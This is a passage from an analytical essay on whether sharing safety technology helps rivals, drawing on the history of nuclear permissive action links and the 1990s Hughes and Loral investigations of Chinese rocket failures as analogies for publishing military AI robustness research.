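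They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants whose choices they analysed, and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the patterns need confirmation in a new experiment.

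The experiment provides little evidence of risk compensation, since people facing a maximum risk of 60 percent were about as careful as those facing 90 percent. But participants risked only their own earnings, whereas an autonomous weapon can harm people who had no part in deciding to field it. The participants also had no safety knowledge to share. A closer test of publication would give both players a way to reduce the risk halfway through the game and then count how often they chose Unsafe.

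## What happened when nuclear locks were shared or withheld

Governments have had to decide several times whether to help a rival keep better control of its weapons. The clearest examples are about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs in the early 1960s and discreetly helped France in the 1970s, but it turned China down and gave Pakistan only simpler equipment. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines several of these decisions. The cases are few and much about them is still secret, but unlike the models of technology races, they involve real governments and weapons.

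### How a coded lock works

The United States first wanted PALs to prevent its allies from using American nuclear weapons without authorisation. During the 1950s it stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion, and in a war allied forces would have fired some of them. American law let only the president authorise their use, but the United States had few physical means of stopping an allied unit that seized a weapon from using it. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, President John F. Kennedy halted deliveries of weapons to European allies until plans for PALs were under way. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American units.

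The exact design of a PAL is secret, but *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reconstructs the main features from public documents. A nuclear weapon needs a precisely timed burst of high-voltage electricity to fire the explosives around its core. A PAL probably keeps a switch in that electrical path open until someone enters the right code. The code is separate from the lock's design, so a thief who takes one lock apart cannot learn how to open the others.

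The early devices were simple mechanical combination locks or electromechanical switches. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. Later PALs use six or twelve digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. If a six-digit lock allowed ten tries, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing correctly. A tamper-resistant skin stops the thief from cutting around the lock. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who suggested that bypassing a PAL would be extremely difficult.

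Other devices prevent a weapon from detonating by accident, which a PAL does not do. In 1966 and 1968, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Engineers try to make weapons "one-point safe", meaning that an explosion starting at any single point cannot set off a nuclear one. They also fit "strong links", which keep electricity away from the detonators, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and disable the weapon before the strong links give way.

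A strong link closes only when it receives a particular pattern of 24 bits. Engineers choose one of about 16.8 million possible patterns that no crash or short circuit is likely to produce. The pattern is unclassified because it only has to be improbable, but a PAL code must be secret because it guards against people. Even excellent accident protection might not stop a thief from using a stolen bomb, and locking a bomb doesn't prevent it from spreading plutonium in a crash.

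American officers disliked PALs at first. They resented the suggestion that the president couldn't trust them, and they feared that a lock might jam when they needed the weapon. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise, and a device that helps with one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

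### A speech for Moscow to hear

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. He described what the United States was doing to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, including the new locks, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do the same. Between 1961 and 1963, American academics and officials also raised the subject with Soviet contacts.

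As far as the public record shows, the Soviets received only the idea of an electrical lock, not any hardware. That may have been enough, because the first PALs were simple. Bellovin suggests that they used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, which Soviet engineers understood well. Once those engineers knew that the Americans considered an electrical lock practical, they could have designed their own without learning anything about American warheads.

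Some Americans objected that locks would let the Soviet Union put its missiles on full alert sooner. Soviet leaders worried about disobedient officers too, and one way to restrain them was to store the warheads under guard, away from the missiles. With reliable locks, the leaders could mount the warheads and still feel in control, which would leave less time in a crisis to notice preparations for an attack or to call one off. Feaver takes this objection seriously in his work on PALs. The Kennedy administration evidently thought the risk worth taking.

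It is unclear whether the speech changed anything. Soviet weapons of the 1950s had no blocking devices like PALs, which came "much later", according to Podvig (2025), a study of Soviet false alarms and nuclear incidents. According to Bellovin, the United States offered the Soviet Union PAL technology in 1971, but the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use and to improve them as it saw fit.

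The Soviet Union's refusal of foreign equipment in 1971 doesn't show that its engineers had ignored the idea in 1962. They could have been working on their own version, and would have had no reason to say so. The history of PALs therefore has the same gap as the evidence on published AI research, since an engineer who borrows an idea from a public source may leave no sign of it.

### Yes-or-no answers for France

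France had nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but American law restricted what US scientists could tell foreigners about warheads. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that the two countries had got around this restriction through "negative guidance". French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans indicated when the French were on the wrong track.

A team with eight possible designs can identify the right one from three yes-or-no answers if it chooses its questions well. But the team must first be able to come up with eight plausible designs, so the method works only for people who already know most of what they need. A research paper that reports failed experiments helps its readers in a similar way.

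The French case is poor evidence about safety assistance alone. France was an ally, though it had left NATO's military command in 1966, and by Ullman's account American advice also helped it improve its missiles and warheads. The case still shows that legal restrictions can fail to prevent cooperation when both governments want it.

### China's requests and the limits on its laboratories

China sought American help with PALs as early as 1982, though accounts of its interest usually start after June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur that year as a private citizen and brought back the request. Officials at the US Department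 of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it. Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted. Ding describes repeated Chinese requests between 1990 and 1999, which the United States did not grant either.

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, spent years arguing for cooperation with China, so his account is that of a participant with a strong view. But he also visited Chinese weapons institutes that few outsiders have seen. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and colleagues concluded that China had built its arsenal mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures for safety. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, and they did not contain insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

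Chinese weapons scientists told the visitors that they were particularly interested in working on the safety and security of warheads. Hecker recommended this as one of four areas for cooperation, along with basic science, converting military research to civilian purposes, and preventing nuclear proliferation. But the State Department confined the programme to non-proliferation and protecting nuclear materials. A committee from six parts of the government supervised it, and many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

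The permitted work included training Chinese specialists to measure and keep track of nuclear material, which the Department of Energy had begun in 1984. By 1994 five had completed long stays at American laboratories, and Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's system for safeguarding such material. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete protection system at a civilian institute in Beijing. But the narrower programme ended Los Alamos's close ties with Chinese weapons scientists, ties that Hecker had hoped would eventually lead to work on warhead safety.

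Laboratory contacts stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American nuclear secrets. A few years later the Chinese side offered to resume them if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both countries. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the warhead scientists mostly stayed out of later cooperation. Civilian cooperation recovered for a time. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. More recently, rivalry between the two governments has derailed official work on nuclear security as well, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that brought experts from the two countries together near Beijing in July.

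Hecker suggested in a 1994 paper that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. This was a guess, and the paper's examples of Russian-Chinese work concern other things. In May 1993, for instance, Russian weapons scientists went to China to calibrate pressure sensors, which are useful in developing nuclear weapons. If Russia did supply locks, the American refusal had little effect on China's control of its arsenal, and the United States lost a chance to learn how that control worked.

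### Pakistan's fear of a kill switch

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that militants might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007) cites a newspaper report that the Bush administration spent $100 million over six years to help secure the arsenal. The money paid for training and basic physical protection, but not PALs. The newspaper had held the story for three years at the administration's request.

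Legal worries were one reason for withholding PALs from Pakistan. Another was that the locks might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons ready for use. The Pentagon had judged in 2001 that Pakistan probably stored its warheads in pieces. A PAL is of little use on an unassembled weapon, and American officials feared that supplying locks would remove a reason for keeping the pieces apart.

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. They had good reason to be careful, because the United States had sanctioned Pakistan over its nuclear programme and might one day want to stop it from using the bomb against India. Checking for such a switch would also be hard, because a modern PAL's tamper protection resists inspection by its owner as well as by a thief.

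In Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), Pakistan's Foreign Office called the report on nuclear weapons security exaggerated and said that its "red lines" in this cooperation had always been clear. It described Pakistan's contacts as an effort to learn from other countries' best practices. A government can learn a practice, such as requiring two people to be present, without installing foreign-made equipment. Pakistani officials have since said that they use code locks of their own, though outsiders have not been able to examine them.

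### Working together in Russia

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of nuclear weapons in countries with little money and uncertain governments. The United States paid for better security, and in 1992 scientists from the American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting one another. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement allowing them to exchange technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads.

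This exchange continued in various forms until 2007. Ding's main example is a joint project to monitor weapons in storage and transport, with sensors that could warn of tampering or dangerous conditions. Such a system is much harder to share than the idea of a lock, because the engineers have to choose sensors that work in a Russian storage site, connect them to Russian equipment and decide which alarms matter, without revealing secret details of the warheads.

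American and Russian scientists managed it partly because they knew each other, and Hecker stresses that they worked as peers. Before the test ban of 1996, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Americans therefore expected to learn from the Russians, but thought the Chinese had more to gain than they did. The work in Russia also had strong political support, because a stolen Russian warhead was an obvious danger to everyone. Since the scientists had both their governments' permission and years of personal contact, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

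### Ding's explanation and its rivals

Ding argues that how a safety technology can spread depends on its complexity. If the device is simple, a competent engineer who hears of the idea can work out the rest. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, which experts will share only if they trust each other not to use the contact for spying or sabotage. On this view, a speech was enough to pass the idea to the Soviet Union in 1962, and the monitoring project with Russia succeeded because the laboratories had built up trust. Trust with China and Pakistan was too weak for sharing the more complicated PALs of the time.

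A simpler explanation, that states help their friends and refuse their enemies, fits some of these cases better than others. It fits the Soviet case badly, since the United States publicised PALs just after the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War. It also doesn't easily explain why the United States refused Agnew's request in 1982, when Washington and Beijing were on good terms and both saw the Soviet Union as a threat. Politics explains the later Chinese case better, because American worries about espionage and proliferation kept warhead safety off the agenda even though scientists on both sides wanted to discuss it.

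The legal explanation also fits some cases better than others. The NPT bars the five nuclear states it recognises from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping other states make them. The treaty seems a weak ground for the 1982 refusal, because China is one of the five and a lock is neither a weapon nor control over one. It is a stronger argument against helping Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear state. American secrecy laws could have been an obstacle in both cases. But officials found a way around them for France, so the law may have mattered most when officials were already reluctant to help.

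Agnew's request also poses a problem for Ding's theory. Bellovin notes that in 1981 half of the American PALs were still mechanical combination locks. If complexity had been the main obstacle, Washington could have offered the Chinese one of those. It refused before any engineers had tried to explain the locks, so a lack of tacit knowledge cannot have stopped the transfer. Ding's theory may still explain why China asked. The basic idea had been public for twenty years by then, and China presumably wanted help with the parts that a speech doesn't convey.

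There is good evidence that tacit knowledge mattered in the civilian work. China's specialists learned to account for nuclear material through courses and long stays at American laboratories. Louis Rosen, who directed a large physics facility at Los Alamos, had told a Chinese vice premier in 1981 to send young scientists abroad for at least a year, because shorter visits would not teach them how good research was done.

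But trust between experts depends partly on politics. Hecker planned to begin with basic science, build trust and then move on to warhead safety, and the US government blocked that plan. If the laboratories didn't trust each other enough to share PALs in 1999, one reason is that officials had kept them from working together. Ding's explanation is therefore most convincing about how a technology can spread once governments allow it, while politics and law better explain whether governments allow it. The evidence cannot separate the effects of trust and political support much further, because there are so few cases and the two were usually present or absent together.

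RAND concludes from the same history that cooperation in an emergency may depend on whether experts have already worked together. The Russian case supports this, but the Soviet case is a partial exception, because a government can publicise a simple idea without knowing anyone on the other side.

### Did locks change how ready the weapons were?

The objection about readiness holds even if the locks work. Suppose the yearly chance of someone using a weapon without authorisation is 1 in 10,000 if the weapon is in pieces, 1 in 1,000 if it is assembled but unlocked, and 1 in 5,000 if it is assembled and locked. The lock cuts the risk from an assembled weapon to a fifth. But if a government would have kept the weapon in pieces without the lock, and assembles it because the lock is available, the risk doubles. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

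The best evidence that locks make governments bolder comes from the United States. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies and allowed deliveries again once he had a plan for PALs. Bellovin adds that American generals dropped their opposition to the locks when they realised that locked weapons could go closer to the front line, because Soviet troops who captured one could not use it. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept growing and peaked at about 7,300 in 1971. Military plans drove much of that growth, and installation of the locks lagged so far behind that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974. Even so, PALs removed an objection to deploying weapons, and critics feared they would do the same in the Soviet Union.

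Soviet readiness rose after McNaughton's speech. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the Soviet military probably kept the warheads for its few long-range missiles in storage, and Podvig finds no sign that its bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons. Kramer (1995) recounts in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that Soviet forces in Cuba stored the warheads separately from the missiles during the crisis. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in underground silos, with warheads mounted, ready to launch within minutes.

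Improved missiles are a more obvious cause of the higher alert than locks, although the timing fits the objection. Early missiles could not stay ready for long, partly because crews had to fuel them shortly before launch. Later missiles could stand fuelled for years. The Soviet Union also wanted to be able to retaliate after an American attack, which gave it a strong reason to keep missiles ready with or without locks. There is no public evidence that locks, or American advice about them, led Soviet leaders to raise the level of alert.

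Readiness also depends on more than whether a warhead is on its missile. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Soviet and Russian arsenals, a high alert would probably include moving the supreme commander to a command centre and switching the command system from regular duty to combat mode. Locks don't directly affect either step, so even a well-documented change in alert level would be hard to attribute to them.

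Withholding American PALs from Pakistan does not seem to have kept its arsenal in a safer condition. In 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that it says can carry a nuclear warhead. The Nasr is meant for use against an invading army, so it would have to be near the fighting and ready quickly. But no public source establishes whether Pakistan keeps any warheads assembled in peacetime, and if its own code locks work, it is not an example of a state without locks.

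China is a similar case. The United States refused to help it with PALs, and for decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, as one would expect if the objection were right. But in recent years the Pentagon has reported that China holds part of its force at higher readiness and is preparing to be able to launch on warning of an attack. The American refusal evidently did not prevent this change. It is unknown whether Chinese locks made the change easier, because China has not disclosed what locks it has.

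No public case shows that sharing PALs raised a rival's alert level or that withholding them kept it low. The fear that sharing would raise alert levels was reasonable, given how the United States behaved in Europe, but it remains untested for the countries that worried American officials.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A PAL is easy to share because it only restrains a weapon, and few AI methods are like that. A rule that makes a drone stop attacking after a set time comes close, but adversarial training does not. The only risk in sharing PALs with the Soviet Union was that it would deploy its weapons differently, while publishing a robustness method also carries the risk that each weapon will work better.

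Other nuclear safety work is a closer match. Chinese scientists told Hecker's group in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their warheads safer, and a test in July 1996 demonstrated the use of insensitive explosives. But research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, shows that the same series of tests also produced smaller and lighter warheads. One of the tests, held in October 1994 while Hecker's group was visiting the institute responsible, demonstrated principles that later helped China put several warheads on one missile. Anyone who had helped China make its warhead designs safer might have had trouble keeping that help separate from the rest of the warhead work.

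The Soviet case most resembles publication, because McNaughton spoke in public, could not choose his audience and received nothing in return. It gives some support for publishing, since the United States judged that a rival's better control of its nuclear weapons served American interests, even at a time of extreme hostility. But McNaughton revealed a single idea that officials had considered beforehand, whereas researchers publish thousands of AI papers a year and nobody in government weighs the effect of each.

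A published AI method can also give readers far more of the know-how they need than a speech about locks. If the researchers release code and trained weights, a reader gets something closer to the device itself. In other cases, a paper provides less of what is needed than the speech did. Soviet engineers who heard about a coded switch knew nearly everything they needed, whereas the Chinese researchers who adapted adversarial training to radar images had to add their own knowledge of how radar waves reflect from metal. AI safety research therefore falls on both sides of Ding's distinction. A stopping rule can spread as an idea, but a weapons laboratory would have to acquire its own data and experience to make a targeting model dependable in bad weather.

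Engineers have less reason to suspect a kill switch in published code than in the sealed device that Pakistan feared, because they can read the code line by line, retype it and run it on their own machines. Trained weights are harder to check, because nobody can yet inspect billions of numbers and be sure that they contain no hidden behaviour. But a military that distrusts a foreign model could use the published method to train its own.

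The owner of a restraint decides whether to use it, wherever it came from. Bellovin says that American strategic missiles had launch locks by 1974, but that the code was set to 00000000. Officers who cared most about being able to fire had apparently made the locks useless, though the US Air Force has disputed this.

Nuclear states have a powerful reason to want control over their weapons, since a single unauthorised launch could destroy the country that made it. But many commanders would accept losing one drone, or having one attack the wrong lorry. A careless military therefore has less reason to fit its drones than its nuclear weapons with a safeguard that only restricts their use. If drones become safer, it can also more easily respond by building more, because they are cheap and need no plutonium.

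## When rocket reliability advice reached China

Advice on reliability can make a weapon work better, whereas a nuclear lock only restrains one. American engineers gave China such advice in the 1990s, after failed Chinese launches had destroyed three American-built satellites. The rockets were from the Long March family, which China had developed from its ballistic missiles and used to launch both civilian and military satellites. This episode gives the strongest support to people who worry about helping a rival.

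In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a Select Committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate what China had learned. Its findings, declassified in May 1999, are known as the Cox Report. The report also contained the spying allegations that ended contacts between US and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

### Two broken nose cones

In December 1992 a Long March 2E carrying Optus B2, an Australian communications satellite, exploded about 48 seconds after lift-off. In January 1995 another 2E failed in much the same way, destroying the Apstar 2 satellite. The American company Hughes had made both satellites.

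Hughes traced both failures to the fairing, the nose cone that protects a satellite while the rocket climbs through the atmosphere. The fairing was wider than the rocket beneath it, a shape that shakes violently near the speed of sound. Strong winter winds added to the strain on both days. Hughes's engineers concluded that either the rivets along a seam or the fibreglass nose dome had failed. None of the rocket's three successful flights had encountered such winds.

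Chinese engineers thought instead that the satellite had vibrated in resonance with the rocket. After the first failure they added rivets to the fairing, but did not strengthen its structure as Hughes had suggested. In a compromise late in 1995, Hughes agreed to modify the part that joined the satellite to the rocket, and China agreed to strengthen the fairing and monitor high-altitude winds more closely. China still did not accept that the fairing was to blame.

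Besides providing a diagnosis, Hughes engineers worked in Beijing with Chinese colleagues on coupled loads analysis, which calculates the forces that a rocket and its satellite exert on each other in flight, and found serious flaws in the Chinese calculations. China then improved its analysis, added bolts and a support beam to the rocket's nose, and set stricter wind limits for launches. Two more 2E rockets flew successfully in November and December 1995.

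Hughes's 1991 export licence forbade any help that might improve Chinese rockets. Hughes told the Select Committee that a Pentagon monitor had approved what the company disclosed after the first failure, but the monitor doubted this. In 1995 a Commerce Department official approved releasing Hughes's findings because he thought the fairing was part of the satellite. He later admitted the mistake.

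### The wrong part of the guidance system

In February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over as it left the launch pad and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. The crash destroyed a nearby village and Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts gave a figure of about 100.

Chinese investigators soon traced the crash to the inertial measurement unit, which measures the rocket's orientation. They thought a wire had broken in the unit's inner frame. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for failed Chinese launches and refused to cover the next launch until outside experts had reviewed the investigation. At China's request, a Loral vice president chaired a review committee of Western engineers, which met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing that April and May.

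The reviewers noticed that a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the telemetry, the measurements the rocket sent back by radio. They suggested two other possible faults, one in a part called the follow-up frame, and recommended tests of all three. On May 10 a Loral engineer faxed their report to China before any US official had reviewed it. A Pentagon analyst found out a few days later from a trade newspaper.

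China began testing the follow-up frame about ten days after the fax and finished within a month. It concluded that joints between gold and aluminium wiring in the frame's amplifier had failed. In April 1997 it announced 44 corrective actions, including discarding the other amplifiers from the same batch.

The Chinese government denied that the reviewers had found the fault. Its response, *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), republished by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a different timeline. In this account, Chinese engineers had suspected the follow-up frame since March and decided on April 9 to simulate its failure, almost two weeks before the reviewers first met. Preparing the simulation took a month. The reviewers worked with the engineers for only four days and never received the full results.

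Both accounts could be partly true. Earlier preparation would explain how China could start testing so soon after the fax. But American records show that China had rejected the follow-up frame as the cause during the Beijing meetings, so the reviewers may have kept it under consideration. In 1998 a team from several US agencies concluded that the report may have helped China find the true cause faster, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

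### From a satellite rocket to a missile

The case for military harm rested partly on the hardware that rockets and missiles share. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in 2003, explains that China used its CSS-4 intercontinental missile as the booster for several Long March models. The same state corporation oversaw both rockets and missiles. Engineers from its rocket academy and a guidance institute attended the 1996 meetings. The CIA compared satellite launchers with ballistic missiles in 11 categories of equipment. Six were the same, including engines and propellants; four were similar, including guidance; and one, the warhead, was unique to missiles.

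The parts the Americans helped to fix were less obviously useful. No Chinese ballistic missile in service had a fairing, though the Select Committee thought future missiles might need one if they carried several warheads or flew from submarines. China has since put several warheads on some of its missiles, but that doesn't show that Hughes's advice helped with their fairings. The committee also judged that engineers could adapt the 3B's guidance unit for the DF-31, a truck-mounted missile that China was then developing, but the interagency team considered the unit an unlikely choice for future missiles.

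The interagency team was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure and could use the same methods on missiles. Alexander Flax, the Select Committee's technical consultant, pointed out that the theory for calculating loads on a fairing was already public. Applying it well involved "as much experience-based art as science", and the Hughes engineers could have passed on that experience. The State Department called the Apstar 2 investigation a "tutorial" and thought it had helped China more than the 1996 review did.

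American agencies agreed that any benefit to China's missiles would be in reliability, not range or accuracy. At the time, China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. If their reliability hypothetically rose from 85 to 95 percent, 19 would be expected to work in an attack instead of 17. The two additional missiles would do great harm to the cities they hit, but they would hardly change the balance between the two countries.

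The agencies disagreed about how much China had gained. In 1996 the CIA found that the review had disclosed no significant missile technology, while the Pentagon saw potential for moderate harm. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in China's deployed long-range missiles and thought help from other countries probably mattered more. The committee nevertheless concluded that the information allowed China to improve its present and future missiles.

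### The critics and the settlements

The most detailed criticism came from *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University assessment. In its chapter on rockets, Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist on Soviet and Chinese missiles, accused the committee of presuming that the companies were guilty and that China had certainly benefited militarily. The committee's report contained no evidence that the lessons of the investigations had improved any missile. Franklin also doubted that the 3B's guidance unit would suit a truck-mounted missile, which has to withstand rough roads and faster acceleration.

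In Franklin's view, the 1996 review was straightforward engineering, and junior Chinese engineers were probably doing much the same analysis. China's corrections were mostly closer management, better environmental tests and stricter quality control. The Americans set an example by refusing to accept an explanation that conflicted with even one measurement, but the insurers made China meet that standard by refusing to cover the next launch.

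Franklin added that reliable Chinese rockets served American interests, because their foreign cargo was mostly American satellites. Reliable rockets were also safer for people living near the launch site. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky similarly complains that the Cox Report lists alleged losses without weighing them against the benefits of scientific contact.

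Some criticism came from John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he accepts that the investigations were unlicensed and transferred technology to China, but also points out that an early rumour that the 1996 crash had compromised American encryption was unfounded.

The Justice Department investigated both companies but brought no criminal charges. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement, with $14 million as a fine and $6 million for better export controls, without admitting the government's charges. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled the State Department's accusations of 123 violations for $32 million. They expressed regret for not obtaining licences and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development. These settlements are good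 evidence that the companies mishandled export rules, but the government did not have to prove that any missile had improved.

### Twenty-eight launches without a failure

China's launch record improved sharply. By China's own count, Long March rockets had flown 57 times by May 1999, with six failures. The Congressional Research Service counts 28 consecutive successes between October 1996 and May 2003. These figures imply that about one launch in seven had failed before the run began. If that rate had continued, the chance of 28 successes in a row would have been less than 2 percent, so luck is a poor explanation.

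American advice can account directly for only part of the improvement. The Long March 2E last flew in 1995, so none of the 28 launches used the fairing that Hughes had helped to correct, though China later developed the rocket for its crewed spacecraft from the 2E. The 3A, 3B and 3C shared the guidance system that failed in 1996, but many of the successful launches used other models.

China could also build a reliable rocket without this help. According to the response republished by FAS, the Long March 2C had flown 14 times in a row without failure before the joint investigation of 1995. Even with all its expertise, the US had four failures in 27 launches of its Titan 4, including three in a row in 1998 and 1999.

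The advice may also have improved testing and quality control, which would have benefited every rocket model. But China had its own reasons to make those changes. In August 1996, three months after the reviewers' report, an older Long March 3 left another satellite in the wrong orbit. At most, the evidence suggests that the advice saved China some time and perhaps prevented the loss of another rocket. Nobody can say how much of the later record it explains.

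### Satellites as munitions

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more permissive rules. Congress reversed this in October 1998, before the Cox committee finished its work, and the change took effect in March 1999. Companies then needed a licence to take part in any launch failure investigation, and had to pay for Pentagon monitors.

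Johnston and colleagues write that the new controls had effects far beyond China. Congress had exempted launches in allied countries from some of them, but the State Department still required licences for exports to France and Canada. The rules also covered university research satellites, although nothing in the Cox Report suggested these were a problem. Stanford withdrew from an international project, and the University of California, Berkeley, began registering as a munitions contractor.

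American manufacturers blamed the rules for lost sales. Their trade association calculated that the US share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. Weak demand, which others blamed, came only after 2000. The association's figures, 19 American orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000, imply that total orders rose from about 25 to 29. The falling share doesn't prove the rules were responsible, since 1997 was an unusually good year for American manufacturers and European competitors may have been improving anyway. A 2001 study by congressional auditors also found that the State and Commerce departments took about the same time to review licences.

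China also lost launch customers, making four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years. The new rules were not the only cause, because from September 2001 separate American sanctions over Chinese missile exports also blocked satellite sales. China's other launches continued, and some carried military communications and reconnaissance satellites. In 2005 it launched Apstar 6, a European satellite that its maker advertised as free of controlled American parts.

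The rules thus reduced China's commercial business without visibly slowing its rocket programme. They also came too late to keep the advice that prompted them from China, which had been using it since 1995. In 2014 the United States returned most commercial communications satellites to Commerce Department control, but it still bars their export to China.

### A diagnosis compared with a paper

Engineers from Hughes and Loral studied the telemetry from particular Chinese rockets, questioned the people who had built them and recommended specific tests. Publishing a paper on robustness is very different, because the researchers never see the PLA's drones. A closer equivalent in AI would be American engineers going through the records of a Chinese drone to find out why it attacks tractors.

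American export law recognised this difference. State Department officials explained that giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article does not require a licence. But an experienced engineer who hands over the same article during a technical discussion may be performing a "defense service", because the engineer's guidance adds to what the article contains. In the fairing failures, the theory was public, but Chinese engineers still got the loads wrong until experienced people worked beside them. This suggests that publication alone often transfers less than its critics fear.

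But the method of diagnosis, which worried officials most, is also the easiest part to put in a paper. The researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used a published technique, without any visiting foreigners, to find that their radar networks relied on the background. A paper that teaches readers to find faults in their own systems could therefore help a rival more than one that repairs a single fault. It would also reach every other military, whereas Loral's fax went to one country. Still, a method helps only an organisation that is willing to act on bad results. Insurers put pressure on China's rocket makers, but nobody outside the PLA can put the same pressure on it over its drones.

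Dates from the 1996 rocket investigations show that Chinese engineers tested the reviewers' suggestion within days, and the history of nuclear locks offers no comparable evidence. More reliable rockets also put more military satellites into orbit, even if the advice was meant to protect commercial ones. Hughes and Loral were trying to keep their customers, and AI researchers likewise usually publish for reasons unrelated to a rival's weapons.

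The investigations do not show that unreliability had kept Chinese weapons out of service. China had already deployed its long-range missiles when the Americans arrived, and it kept launching its own satellites between the failures. The case therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a rival will use help with reliability than to the claim that such help leads it to deploy weapons it would otherwise have held back.
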